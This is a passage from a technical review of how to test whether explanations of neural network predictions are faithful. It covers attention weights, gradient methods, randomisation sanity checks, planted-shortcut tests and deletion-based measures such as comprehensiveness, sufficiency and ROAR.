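The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that adversarial weights exist and should worry anyone who wants attention to provide one true, faithful explanation. They see no problem with alternative explanations if an explanation only needs to be plausible. Jain and Wallace limit their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks. They also accept that a text may have several valid explanations, although they would want a model to highlight all of them.

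### Repairing attention or replacing it

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, investigated why altering attention weights affects predictions so little. They passed each hidden state through the classifier on its own and found that in ordinary models, even the states of neutral words often gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. On one of the news tasks, the average state gave a probability of 0.89, where 0.5 would be neutral. Training rewards only the correct label, so the BiLSTM can overwrite information about individual words.

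One of their remedies adds a penalty during training for any distance between a word's hidden state and its embedding $e_t$:

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t-e_t\|^2$$

Here T is the number of words and δ sets the strength of the penalty. The average probability on the news task fell to 0.62. With the penalty, shuffling the weights on film reviews lowered F1 by 43 points (out of 100) instead of 13. F1 with unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The weights therefore had more influence on the output, and each state was more closely tied to its own word.

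This remedy requires training the model with explanation in mind, so it cannot help with a model already in use. Tutek and Šnajder do not consider it sufficient for decisions where a single bad explanation could do harm. In a preliminary experiment, they found that extra layers made ordinary models less sensitive to their attention weights. With three BiLSTM layers, shuffling the weights lowered performance on film reviews by only 1.4 points.

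Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question the need to repair attention as an explanation. Most papers in the dispute aim to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and usually assume that the user is a developer who needs a faithful answer. Gradients, occlusion and related methods were designed for that purpose. They cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to judge attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients instead. Attention requires less computation, but in their view a single backward pass is fast enough.

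They argue only about which method suits the task better. They acknowledge that the alternatives can also be unreliable, and that a list of word scores is a very limited explanation of a deep network. They also accept that attention may have other uses, citing a study in which attention weights trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster. In summarising the dispute, they note a further limit of the early experiments. Attention matters much more in translation than in classifying a single text, and translation models get substantially worse with equal attention weights.

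In a later test, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) left the weights unchanged and measured how much information the hidden states contain about the model's output (*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*). They grouped the states by weight rank, putting the highest-weighted state from every text in one group, the second-highest in the next, and so on. They then estimated each group's mutual information with the output, which is zero if knowing the state does not help to predict the output. To check whether groups with larger weights had more mutual information, they used a version of Kendall's τ that emphasises the top ranks.

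The average was 0.80 for additive attention, the type used in most of the earlier experiments, but only 0.45 for scaled dot-product attention, the type used in transformers. It was 0.92 for additive attention with a BiLSTM, and training an adversary by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method lowered it by no more than 0.09. The adversary's weights may therefore follow its own informative states, as expected if both sets of weights were accurate. But the test is about states, not words, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If a state is informative only because the BiLSTM has copied the prediction into it, a highlight on the corresponding word would be wrong. The test also averages over many texts, so it cannot show whether any single highlight is accurate.

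### Attention in current language models

Transformer language models have dozens of layers, each with many attention heads that compute separate weights. The survey *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) calls the raw weights unreliable as causal explanations of a model's decisions. Another survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers should test by intervening on the heads.

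One problem, reported by Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Explain't*, is that by the middle layers the representation at a word's position has lost much of its similarity to that word's original embedding. When they shuffled the embeddings or added noise to the attention scores, the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured. This second finding is a judgement by eye, though so are many of the interpretations it challenges.

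Attention rollout tries to trace words through the layers. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the method multiplies the layers' attention matrices:

$$\tilde A=\prod_{\ell}\tfrac12\bigl(A^{(\ell)}+I\bigr)$$

The identity matrix I represents the part of each representation that bypasses the attention layer. A related method, attention flow, treats the layers as a network of pipes. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), another survey, reports that tracing information this way agrees better with the results of gradient and word-removal methods than raw attention does, and that combining attention with gradients generally works better than using attention alone.

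Rollout still uses only the weights, and a weight does not show what it multiplies. Suppose an attention layer gives one word a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and the values it combines are −1 and 4. The output is −0.7 + 1.2 = 0.5, so the word with most of the weight pulled the output down. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, account for this by multiplying the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector $v_j$ and its alignment with the layer's output o:

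$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\|v_j\|}{\|o\|}\,\cos(o,v_j)$$

These contributions sum to one and can be negative. In the example, they are −1.4 and 2.4.

The difference is largest for the first token, which often receives a lot of attention but contributes little. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions, or 45% when the first token was excluded. Adding alignment raised the 45% to 83%. Cunningham and Cirone then removed the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Raw attention was the least faithful of four measures in all four models tested, and contribution weights were the most faithful. However, these contributions describe a layer's output, and later layers may use that output in ways the formula does not capture.

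Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, applied the older style of experiment to models that generate text. They increased the attention on punctuation and on words such as "the" and "of" by 16–24%. This had no effect on predictions in two models, appeared to worsen them in a third, and had mixed effects in a fourth that roughly cancelled out. They conclude that attention largely describes the computation without controlling it. Their evidence for this is limited because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back but tested predictions at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed attention only to function words and punctuation, which few people would want in a highlight.

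The best case for attention now comes from methods that learn which heads to use. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging all the heads works well for some models and badly for others. In one example, a model answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head put its weight on the distances of the three relevant kicks, while others put theirs on unrelated text. Their method, AT2, gives each head h in layer ℓ a learned coefficient θ, and scores a part i of the input by

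$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that the head gives to that part while the model generates the answer. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of 2,000 training examples and recorded how the probability of the model's response changed.

On new examples, AT2 predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that carry out many removals for each text, even for a model where simple averaging did poorly. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but explaining a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone would still use attention, and this combination of accuracy and speed is a practical reason. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) takes a similar approach to images,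 using attention from 1,152 heads to estimate the effect of removing each image region.

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, defend a simpler method that scores words by how consistently they receive the most attention across layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less delay. AT2 has the clearer justification, because it learns from measured effects instead of assuming that attention indicates importance. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removing text, and use that definition both to train AT2 and to evaluate it. If removing text is a poor way to find out what a model relied on, AT2 will reproduce the errors of removal-based methods with less computation.

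## Tests in which the right answer is known

A test of an explanation method is stronger when researchers know beforehand what an accurate explanation must show. Comparing attention with gradients, or gradients with the effects of removing text, is weaker because none of these is known to be correct. Researchers can instead explain an untrained network, which has learned nothing, so a convincing explanation of it is misleading. They can also plant a cue in the training data, confirm that the model depends on it, and check whether the explanation highlights it.

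### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the learned numbers in trained image classifiers with random ones and checked how much the heatmaps changed. They randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output end, and, in a separate test, one at a time. A heatmap that hardly changes cannot reflect what the network learned. To warn against judging heatmaps by eye, they also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any network. Its output looked strikingly like that of some explanation methods.

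In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. An explanation of how images relate to their correct labels should look different for these networks than for normally trained ones.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which builds its map from gradients at a late layer, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same map even when every layer was random. A combination of GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation failed in the same way.

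The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how the team compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the rankings of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the signs of the scores, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. A black pixel has the value 0, so with a black baseline its score is 0 for any network. An unsigned map of a white digit on a black background therefore shows mostly the digit.

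This problem is much smaller for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the weight test on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. After randomisation, the median similarity between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores was close to zero. Adding up the scores within a word's embedding tends to cancel positive and negative terms, so the input leaves no lasting pattern. Their averages cover only ten examples, but this cancellation is a good explanation of the result, so the pictures in which the bird stays visible after randomisation are no reason to reject Integrated Gradients for text.

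### Objections to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images distorts the test. A picture of a single digit contains nothing else to respond to, so maps for a trained and a random network could both mark the digit, and both be right. In their version, the effect of training on the map for an image x is an average over the tasks t that the image could belong to:

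$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t \bigl[S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\bigr]\Pr(t\mid x)$$

Here S is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The original test included only ordinary tasks.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where training should change the map. In one, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape. In another task, two photographs appeared side by side and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object in the examples they show, and its maps looked different from those for a random network. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

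Their examples refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation does not depend on what a network has learned, but they don't show that it is accurate on ordinary photographs, where its maps barely change and nobody knows what the right map is.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. The usual measure of similarity between two image maps A and B includes the factor

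$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and C is a small constant. A method that returned random numbers would have a covariance of about zero, and so would get a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which may account for part of their success.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the top layers are random. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can, so the grass should get a low score before and after randomisation. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are at least ten times as large. Their theorem shows that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of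 contributing more to a randomised unit. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged. When the team randomised one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original scores.

The researchers began this work because Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did badly on the randomisation test but better than plain gradients when they blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs. LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each unit. Five members of the team helped to invent LRP. The blurring test also has weaknesses, and their argument about the lower layers cannot explain why maps from Guided Backpropagation persist when every layer is random. But their recommendation is sensible, because the randomisation test can establish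 whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, while a larger effect does not make one method better than another.

### Comparing an explanation with explicit alternatives

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result for a BERT network with random weights. When the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with the sentences' sentiment at the usual 5% level, and a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment from them.

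A standard correction for multiple comparisons removes the false correlations, but some false alarms are harder to remove. The paper therefore proposes testing any explanation against explicit alternatives. A researcher could apply the same method to a network that has random weights, has one random block, is only partly trained, or was trained on shuffled labels. Suppose a method's highlights include "not" in 40% of negative reviews. If the figure is about as high for random networks, the method is responding to something about the word that the classifier did not have to learn.

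If the test uses B random networks, its smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 networks are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a low bar. A highlight can depend on training and still mark the wrong words. According to the paper, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. It recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily. For the programs that accept either "superb" or "delightful", a method that observes only their outputs would have to report both possibilities.

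### Planting a shortcut in text

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but that a developer would not expect to work elsewhere. Some film-review classifiers, for example, have learned to ignore most of a review if it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". Highlights could help developers find such rules, but only if the methods agree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a sentence in which one method gave "eastwood" the highest score, two others gave it the lowest and a fourth gave it a middling one.

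To find out which methods to trust, they copied examples from a real dataset, inserted artificial tokens at random positions, and set the labels according to a rule about those tokens. These examples made the training data 20% larger. There were three kinds of rule:

- **Single token:** one of two tokens appears, and it determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third token is also present.
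- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first determines the label.

The team then confirmed that the models had learned the rules. On a test set where every example contained the shortcut, models trained with the shortcut reached nearly 100% accuracy, while models trained on the original data stayed at 50%. Since the rest of the text did not help predict these labels, an accurate method should rank the shortcut tokens first.

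The experiment covered two types of network, BERT and an LSTM (a recurrent network), and three datasets: short film-review sentences, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted one top-ranked token for the first rule and two for the others. Each range covers the nine combinations of dataset and rule:

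| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, padding baseline | 0.14–0.79 | 0.67–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline (BERT) or unknown-word baseline (LSTM) | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
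| LIME, 3,000 fragments | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The length of the gradient is the simplest of these scores, and some researchers dismiss it because it is never negative. It was the best method for BERT by a wide margin. For the LSTM, it usually found only one of two shortcut tokens, and most of the other methods did better.

Scoring each token by the mean of its gradient vector instead of the vector's length lowered the precision for BERT from nearly 1 to about 0.4. This is probably because positive and negative components cancel in the mean. For example, the vector (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of 0. Another team had found single-token shortcuts only 12–13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of the mean.

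The precision of Integrated Gradients depended on the baseline. With the all-zero baseline that its inventors recommend for text, it had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine combinations, despite requiring more computation. Precision also depended on whether the method explained the model's raw scores or its probabilities. For a single token in Wikipedia comments, with the mask-token baseline, precision was 0.69 for raw scores and 0.27 for probabilities. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

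A method that did well on one rule could do poorly on another. For the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time in full film reviews, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the token mattered only in context. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance, but most of the differences discussed here are large.

### Making sure that the model needs the cue

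A planted cue gives a known answer only if the model must rely on it. In an earlier test on pictures of dogs and birds, the background matched the label perfectly, and the researchers concluded that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, 2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it could classify well from the background alone, the animal alone, or both, so a map that marked the animal might have been right.

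Zhou and colleagues prevent this by assigning the labels at random before adding the cue. The original image then contains no information about the new label, and a model can only do well by using the cue. They trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, adding a watermark, blur, noise, or a change of brightness or colour to the images in one class. For the 70 classifiers that exceeded 95% accuracy, they measured how much of the total attribution fell in the altered region F:

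$$\text{Attr\%}=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The researchers expected values near 100%, but no method reached this consistently. SHAP was the best of five methods, averaging 69% for regions that covered an average of 40% of the image. It did well on watermarks but less well on some other changes. Methods also tended to mark a watermark more reliably than the place where one was missing, even though its absence determined the other label. Text highlights have the same limitation because they cannot mark a missing word.

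This measure can be low even when a highlight is correct. Suppose the cue covers 5% of the pixels and each of those pixels scores ten times as much as any other. The cue then receives 50 units of attribution and the rest of the image 95, so Attr% is only 34%. Yet a highlight of the top 5% of pixels would cover exactly the cue. The low percentages show that the scores contain a lot of noise, but not that the top-scoring parts are wrong.

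For text, the team used beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. An attention model of the kind Wiegreffe and Pinter studied reached over 97% accuracy, which was possible only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention. Some stood out from neighbouring words, but not from the review as a whole.

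In a harder version, the articles in one half of the review determined the label and those in the other half were decoys. One trained model put almost all its attention on the informative articles. This pattern did not persist when the team retrained the model ten times, although accuracy stayed above 97%. Across the 11 runs, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. A developer who had trained only the first model might have concluded that attention was very good at identifying the words that determined the label.

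Select-then-predict models did much better. Their highlights were nearly perfect on the simple version in all but one setting. On the harder version, they marked almost only articles, but some of these were decoys, particularly in the 2016 design. A reader would wrongly infer that the decoys had affected the decision.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone explains a real model. The developer would train a similar model that must use a known cue, then check whether the chosen method finds that cue. The results for BERT and the LSTM support this advice, since a method that works well on one can fail on the other.

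### Did the answer come from the passage?

Conflicts between a passage and a language model's memory provide another kind of known answer, and one that doesn't require retraining the model. Sun and colleagues built their evaluation on such conflicts, like the passage that places Newport County's headquarters in Ankara. They first asked each model the question without a passage, and kept only cases where the passage contradicted its answer. They then tested four scenarios:

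| Scenario | What the model receives with the question |
|---|---|
| Conflicting | One passage whose answer contradicts the model's memory |
| Irrelevant | One passage about something else, containing a tempting wrong answer |
| Double-conflicting | Two passages with different answers, both contradicting its memory |
| Mixed | One irrelevant and one conflicting passage |

The questions came from four datasets. In World Capital and CounterFact, the passage is about one short sentence long, while in Fakepedia and ConflictQA it is roughly 13 to 19 times as long. The five models were GPT2-XL, two sizes of Pythia and two of Qwen2.5, ranging from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

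Three of the four explanation methods were standard: occlusion with a padding token, Integrated Gradients, and the weights of one influential attention head in the last layer. The fourth, MechLight, is the team's own. It looks for the attention head, in any layer, that does most to favour the given answer over its rival. For an answer taken from the passage, the score of head h in layer ℓ is

$$S^{(\ell,h)}=\text{logit}^{(\ell,h)}(\text{passage answer})-\text{logit}^{(\ell,h)}(\text{memory answer})$$

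where each term is the head's direct contribution to the model's raw score for that answer. MechLight picks the head with the highest score and highlights the words that it attends to. Later layers may cancel a head's contribution, so the chosen head might matter less than its score suggests.

One set of measures tests whether a highlight reveals the source of an answer. The rank margin compares answers that came from memory, M, with answers that came from the passage, C:

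$$\Delta\text{Rank}=\text{Rank}(\text{passage},M)-\text{Rank}(\text{passage},C)$$

Here Rank is the average position of the passage's words among the five highest-scoring words, where 1 is the highest. A positive margin means these words rank higher when the model used the passage. A related measure gives the top five scores to a simple statistical predictor and calculates how much of the uncertainty about the source they remove. To test whether a highlight finds the exact words, the team averaged the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which is 1 for first place and 0.1 for tenth.

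The table gives results for the conflicting scenario. The reciprocal ranks are medians across models and datasets, except for attention, where the figure is a mean:

| Method | Uncertainty about the source removed | Reciprocal rank of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MechLight | 16.5% | 0.345 |
| Occlusion | 19.8% | 0.175 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 9% | 0.310 |
| Attention | about 9% | 0.147 |

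Even the best methods left about 80% of the uncertainty unresolved. The rank margins for Integrated Gradients and attention were mostly close to zero, and often negative. MechLight had positive margins most often, while those for occlusion varied widely between models and datasets. When the task was to identify which of two passages the model had used, MechLight removed 24.9% of the uncertainty and occlusion 17.9%.

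Integrated Gradients was poor at revealing the source but nearly as good as MechLight at locating the answer. The method may highlight likely answers whether or not the model used them, which would explain both results. Sun and colleagues take a reciprocal rank of about 0.3 to mean that the answer is often among the top three words. But a method that put the answer first in 30% of cases and twentieth in the rest would score 0.335, and its highlights would usually miss the answer.

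With two passages, every method had a bias towards one position. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients favoured the second passage, which was closer to the question, while attention and MechLight favoured the first. In the datasets with longer passages, this bias was often strong enough to rank the unused passage above the one the model had used. Swapping the passages did not remove the bias, so their content did not cause it. The models may be sensitive to position, and Sun and colleagues could not distinguish this from a fault in the methods.

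They also examined 50 failures per dataset in which the model had copied the answer from the passage but none of the top five words was the answer. Common words and punctuation ranked highest in about a third of failures with short passages. In about half of the ConflictQA failures, the highlights fell on names or descriptions near the answer. Some highlights were concentrated on words in the question, such as "what" and "who".

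MechLight's lead is less secure than it looks, because the method receives information that the others do not. It needs both candidate answers, and it selects heads by one criterion when the model answers from the passage and by the opposite criterion when the model answers from memory. The scores in the two groups may differ because the heads differ, which would help the statistical predictor even if the highlighted words were of no use to a reader. A user would also have to find the rival answer before applying the method. Still, the success of a well-chosen head is consistent with AT2, which works by learning which heads to use.

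The known answers are not all equally certain either. "Ankara" can hardly have come from memory, but "Newport" appears in both the question and the passage about the football club, so a model that answers "Newport" might not be relying on memory. Whether "Ankara" should always be the top word is also debatable, because the model needed "headquarters" to recognise it as the answer. A highlight on nearby words may therefore be partly right.

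Sun and colleagues also ran the standard deletion tests, which ranked the methods differently. For Qwen2.5-7B with one conflicting passage, attention had the highest comprehensiveness on both datasets, although it was poor at revealing the source. For Pythia-6.9B, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness. The unusual inputs produced by deleting words may partly explain the disagreement.

### How planted cues differ from ordinary evidence

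A planted cue is usually one or two words that fully determine the label, in a text with no other useful evidence. In ordinary reviews, several words support the same label. Occlusion would easily find a single planted token, because deleting it removes all the evidence, but it can miss both words in "superb and delightful", because deleting either one leaves the other. A method can therefore pass a planted test and still fail on ordinary text. Failing a planted test is stronger evidence than passing one, since a method that misses the only useful word in a text is unlikely to do better when the evidence is spread out.

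Real cues also vary in strength. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) trained models to recognise a piece of clothing placed on a photograph. They planted a cue that matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. The cue was a coloured square, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. As the match became stronger, the models did better on images with the same pattern and worse on images where the cue was random, so they depended more on the cue. A highlight can mark the square, but the tint affects every pixel, so no part of the image is the correct highlight. The style or length of a review could influence a text classifier in a similar way.

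The same experiment also shows that highlights can become much more plausible with little improvement in a model's behaviour. Training models to make their explanations match the outline of the clothing raised the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but it raised accuracy on images with a random cue by at most 1.6 points on average.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study ordinary errors with no planted cue. They collected 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction-following, mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. Average input length ranged from 54 to over 12,000 tokens. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They then used a version of LRP to explain why the model had produced the wrong token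 instead of the alternative.

Only 17–41% of the failures on each test, about 200 in all, met the researchers' conditions. In most of these, except in mathematics, the researchers could see a sign of the failure in the highlighted input. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. For example, a model told to write a travel plan without commas used one anyway. The word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the error in the smallest model, but it did in a larger one. In mathematics, many errors remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores through the network's layers. One model wrote a wrong digit in its approximation of 1.0175 to the power of 20, and highlighting the numbers in the question cannot show how the calculation went wrong.

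These results are closer to what a developer needs, but there is no known answer to check them against. Two of the researchers judged whether each highlight revealed the failure, and they already knew what the failure was. If a model breaks a rule about commas, anyone would expect a low score for "commas", so that score may seem convincing even if the method is wrong. The masking test gives better evidence, since masking about two of the top-scoring words on average was enough to reverse the model's preference for the wrong token. A blind version of the study could mix in highlights from networks with randomised weights, to measure how often the judges see a sign of failure in a model that has learned nothing.

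## Tests that delete or keep the highlighted words

Most texts have no planted cue, so researchers usually test highlights by deleting words and measuring how the model's output changes. Let R be the highlighted words, x∖R the text without them, and f the model's score for the label it predicted on the full text x. The two most common measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R)=f(x)-f(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}(R)=f(x)-f(R)$$

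A highlight counts as more faithful when its comprehensiveness is higher or its sufficiency is lower. Both measures became standard through *ERASER* (2019), a collection of text datasets in which people had marked the words that supported each label. *ERASER* averages each measure over highlights of several lengths, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%. Researchers still use both measures. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), for example, applies rescaled versions to highlights for human-rights cases.

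The toy model shows what the two measures capture. It scores "not bad" 0.5, "not" 0, "bad" −1 and an empty text 0.

| Highlight | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5 |
| "not bad" | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |

"Not" is the best highlight by comprehensiveness, and the whole phrase is the best by sufficiency. "Not" and "bad" have the same two scores, but swapped, because deleting one of two words is the same as keeping the other. In general, the comprehensiveness of a highlight equals the sufficiency of all the words outside it.

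Adding "bad" to the highlight lowers comprehensiveness from 1.5 to 0.5, even though the longer highlight leaves nothing out. Deleting only "not" leaves "bad", which the model scores far below an empty text. The 1.5 therefore partly measures how negative "bad" is by itself, in a text created by the deletion. Sufficiency needs a limit on highlight length, because a highlight covering the entire text always gets a perfect 0.

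If the test removes words in the same way as occlusion, the comprehensiveness of a one-word highlight equals that word's occlusion score, so no method can score higher than occlusion when choosing a single word. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) mention a general form of this objection in *Normalized AOPC*. A deletion measure is itself a kind of explanation method, so a good result may only show that the tested method is similar to the measure.

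### Fragments that people cannot understand

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, took deletion much further with input reduction, which repeatedly removes the word with the lowest importance score for as long as the prediction stays the same. The words left at the end should be the important ones. They tried it on models that answer questions about a paragraph or an image, or decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and shortened only the question or the second sentence.

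One question about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla was "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the 0 the full question would get.

On average, between 1.5 and 2.3 words remained, depending on the task. When people saw only these words, their F1 score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 (out of 100), and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%. When they had to choose between a reduced input and one with words removed at random, they chose each about half the time.

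A model may need very little of a question, but it may also reach the same answer in a different way when words are removed. With the full question, it might use "spend" and "money" to find the answer, whereas with only "did", it might choose whichever phrase in the paragraph looks most like an answer. If it chooses the same phrase both times, "did" scores very well on sufficiency without having contributed to the original answer.

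Sometimes a strange fragment does reveal a fault in the model. One paragraph described where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the model's confidence hardly changed. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a fault in the model, since a highlight that omits "Broncos" correctly shows how little the model relied on the word. They attribute the high confidence to training, which does not teach a model to assign low confidence to fragments.

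They also found that importance scores can change sharply as words are deleted. In a question about which company had won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important after one more deletion. Tests that delete several words usually follow the ranking computed for the full text, so they do not account for these changes.

### What the score of a fragment depends on

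When a model's confidence drops after words are deleted, those words may have been important, or the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) raise this problem for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the objection incomplete. They argue that the cause of the drop is clear for a given trained model, because only the input changed, and that asking what would have happened if the remaining text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

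Their own argument starts from readers' expectation that a highlight reflects what the model learned from its data. On inputs unlike that data, however, the output also depends on the network's random starting weights and on assumptions built into its design. Suppose someone trains a classifier on single words, then measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a placeholder for missing text. The training data never included the mask token, so it did not determine the classifier's output for that token.

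For instance, one training run might give the mask token a score of 0.5 and another might give it 0.9. A word that scores 0.95 in both runs has a comprehensiveness of 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second, even though the model's response to the word itself is the same.

The way a test removes words also matters. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing the same random words, using the loss of accuracy to estimate how unfamiliar the resulting inputs were to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the missing words. Replacing the words' embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 points more than the mask token did. Filling the gaps with likely words and averaging the predictions often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best option. This is surprising, because it was the only option that produced complete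 sentences. The new words may have supplied misleading evidence.

Unfamiliarity with fragments also has a large effect on the scores. Random search tries many random highlights and keeps the one that does best on the test. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness of the highlights it found fell from 56 to 32 (out of 100) when the model's training had included fragments.

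Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons when both had the same limit on computation, usually 1,000 runs of the model. This is weak evidence that random search's highlights are faithful, because it selects them for sufficiency and so may find fragments like "did".

### Retraining after deletion

Hooker and colleagues propose retraining the model so that the damaged inputs are no longer unfamiliar. Their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), removes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks on what is left, and measures their accuracy. A large fall in accuracy suggests that the missing pixels contained useful information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a retrained network still reached 63.5% accuracy with 90% of the input removed, compared with 76.7% on intact images. Without retraining,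 a fall in accuracy could therefore be due to the unfamiliarity of the images rather than a loss of information.

Many popular methods did no better on ROAR than a random choice of pixels. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared did better, and both combine explanations of many noisy copies of an image.

However, retraining produces a different network from the one that made the original decision. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection, and *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates which features matter in a dataset more than which ones a particular model uses. For example, Program A checks for "superb" before "delightful", so the correct highlight in reviews containing both words is "superb". But a model retrained without that word could use "delightful" and lose no accuracy. ROAR would then count the correct highlight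 as a failure.

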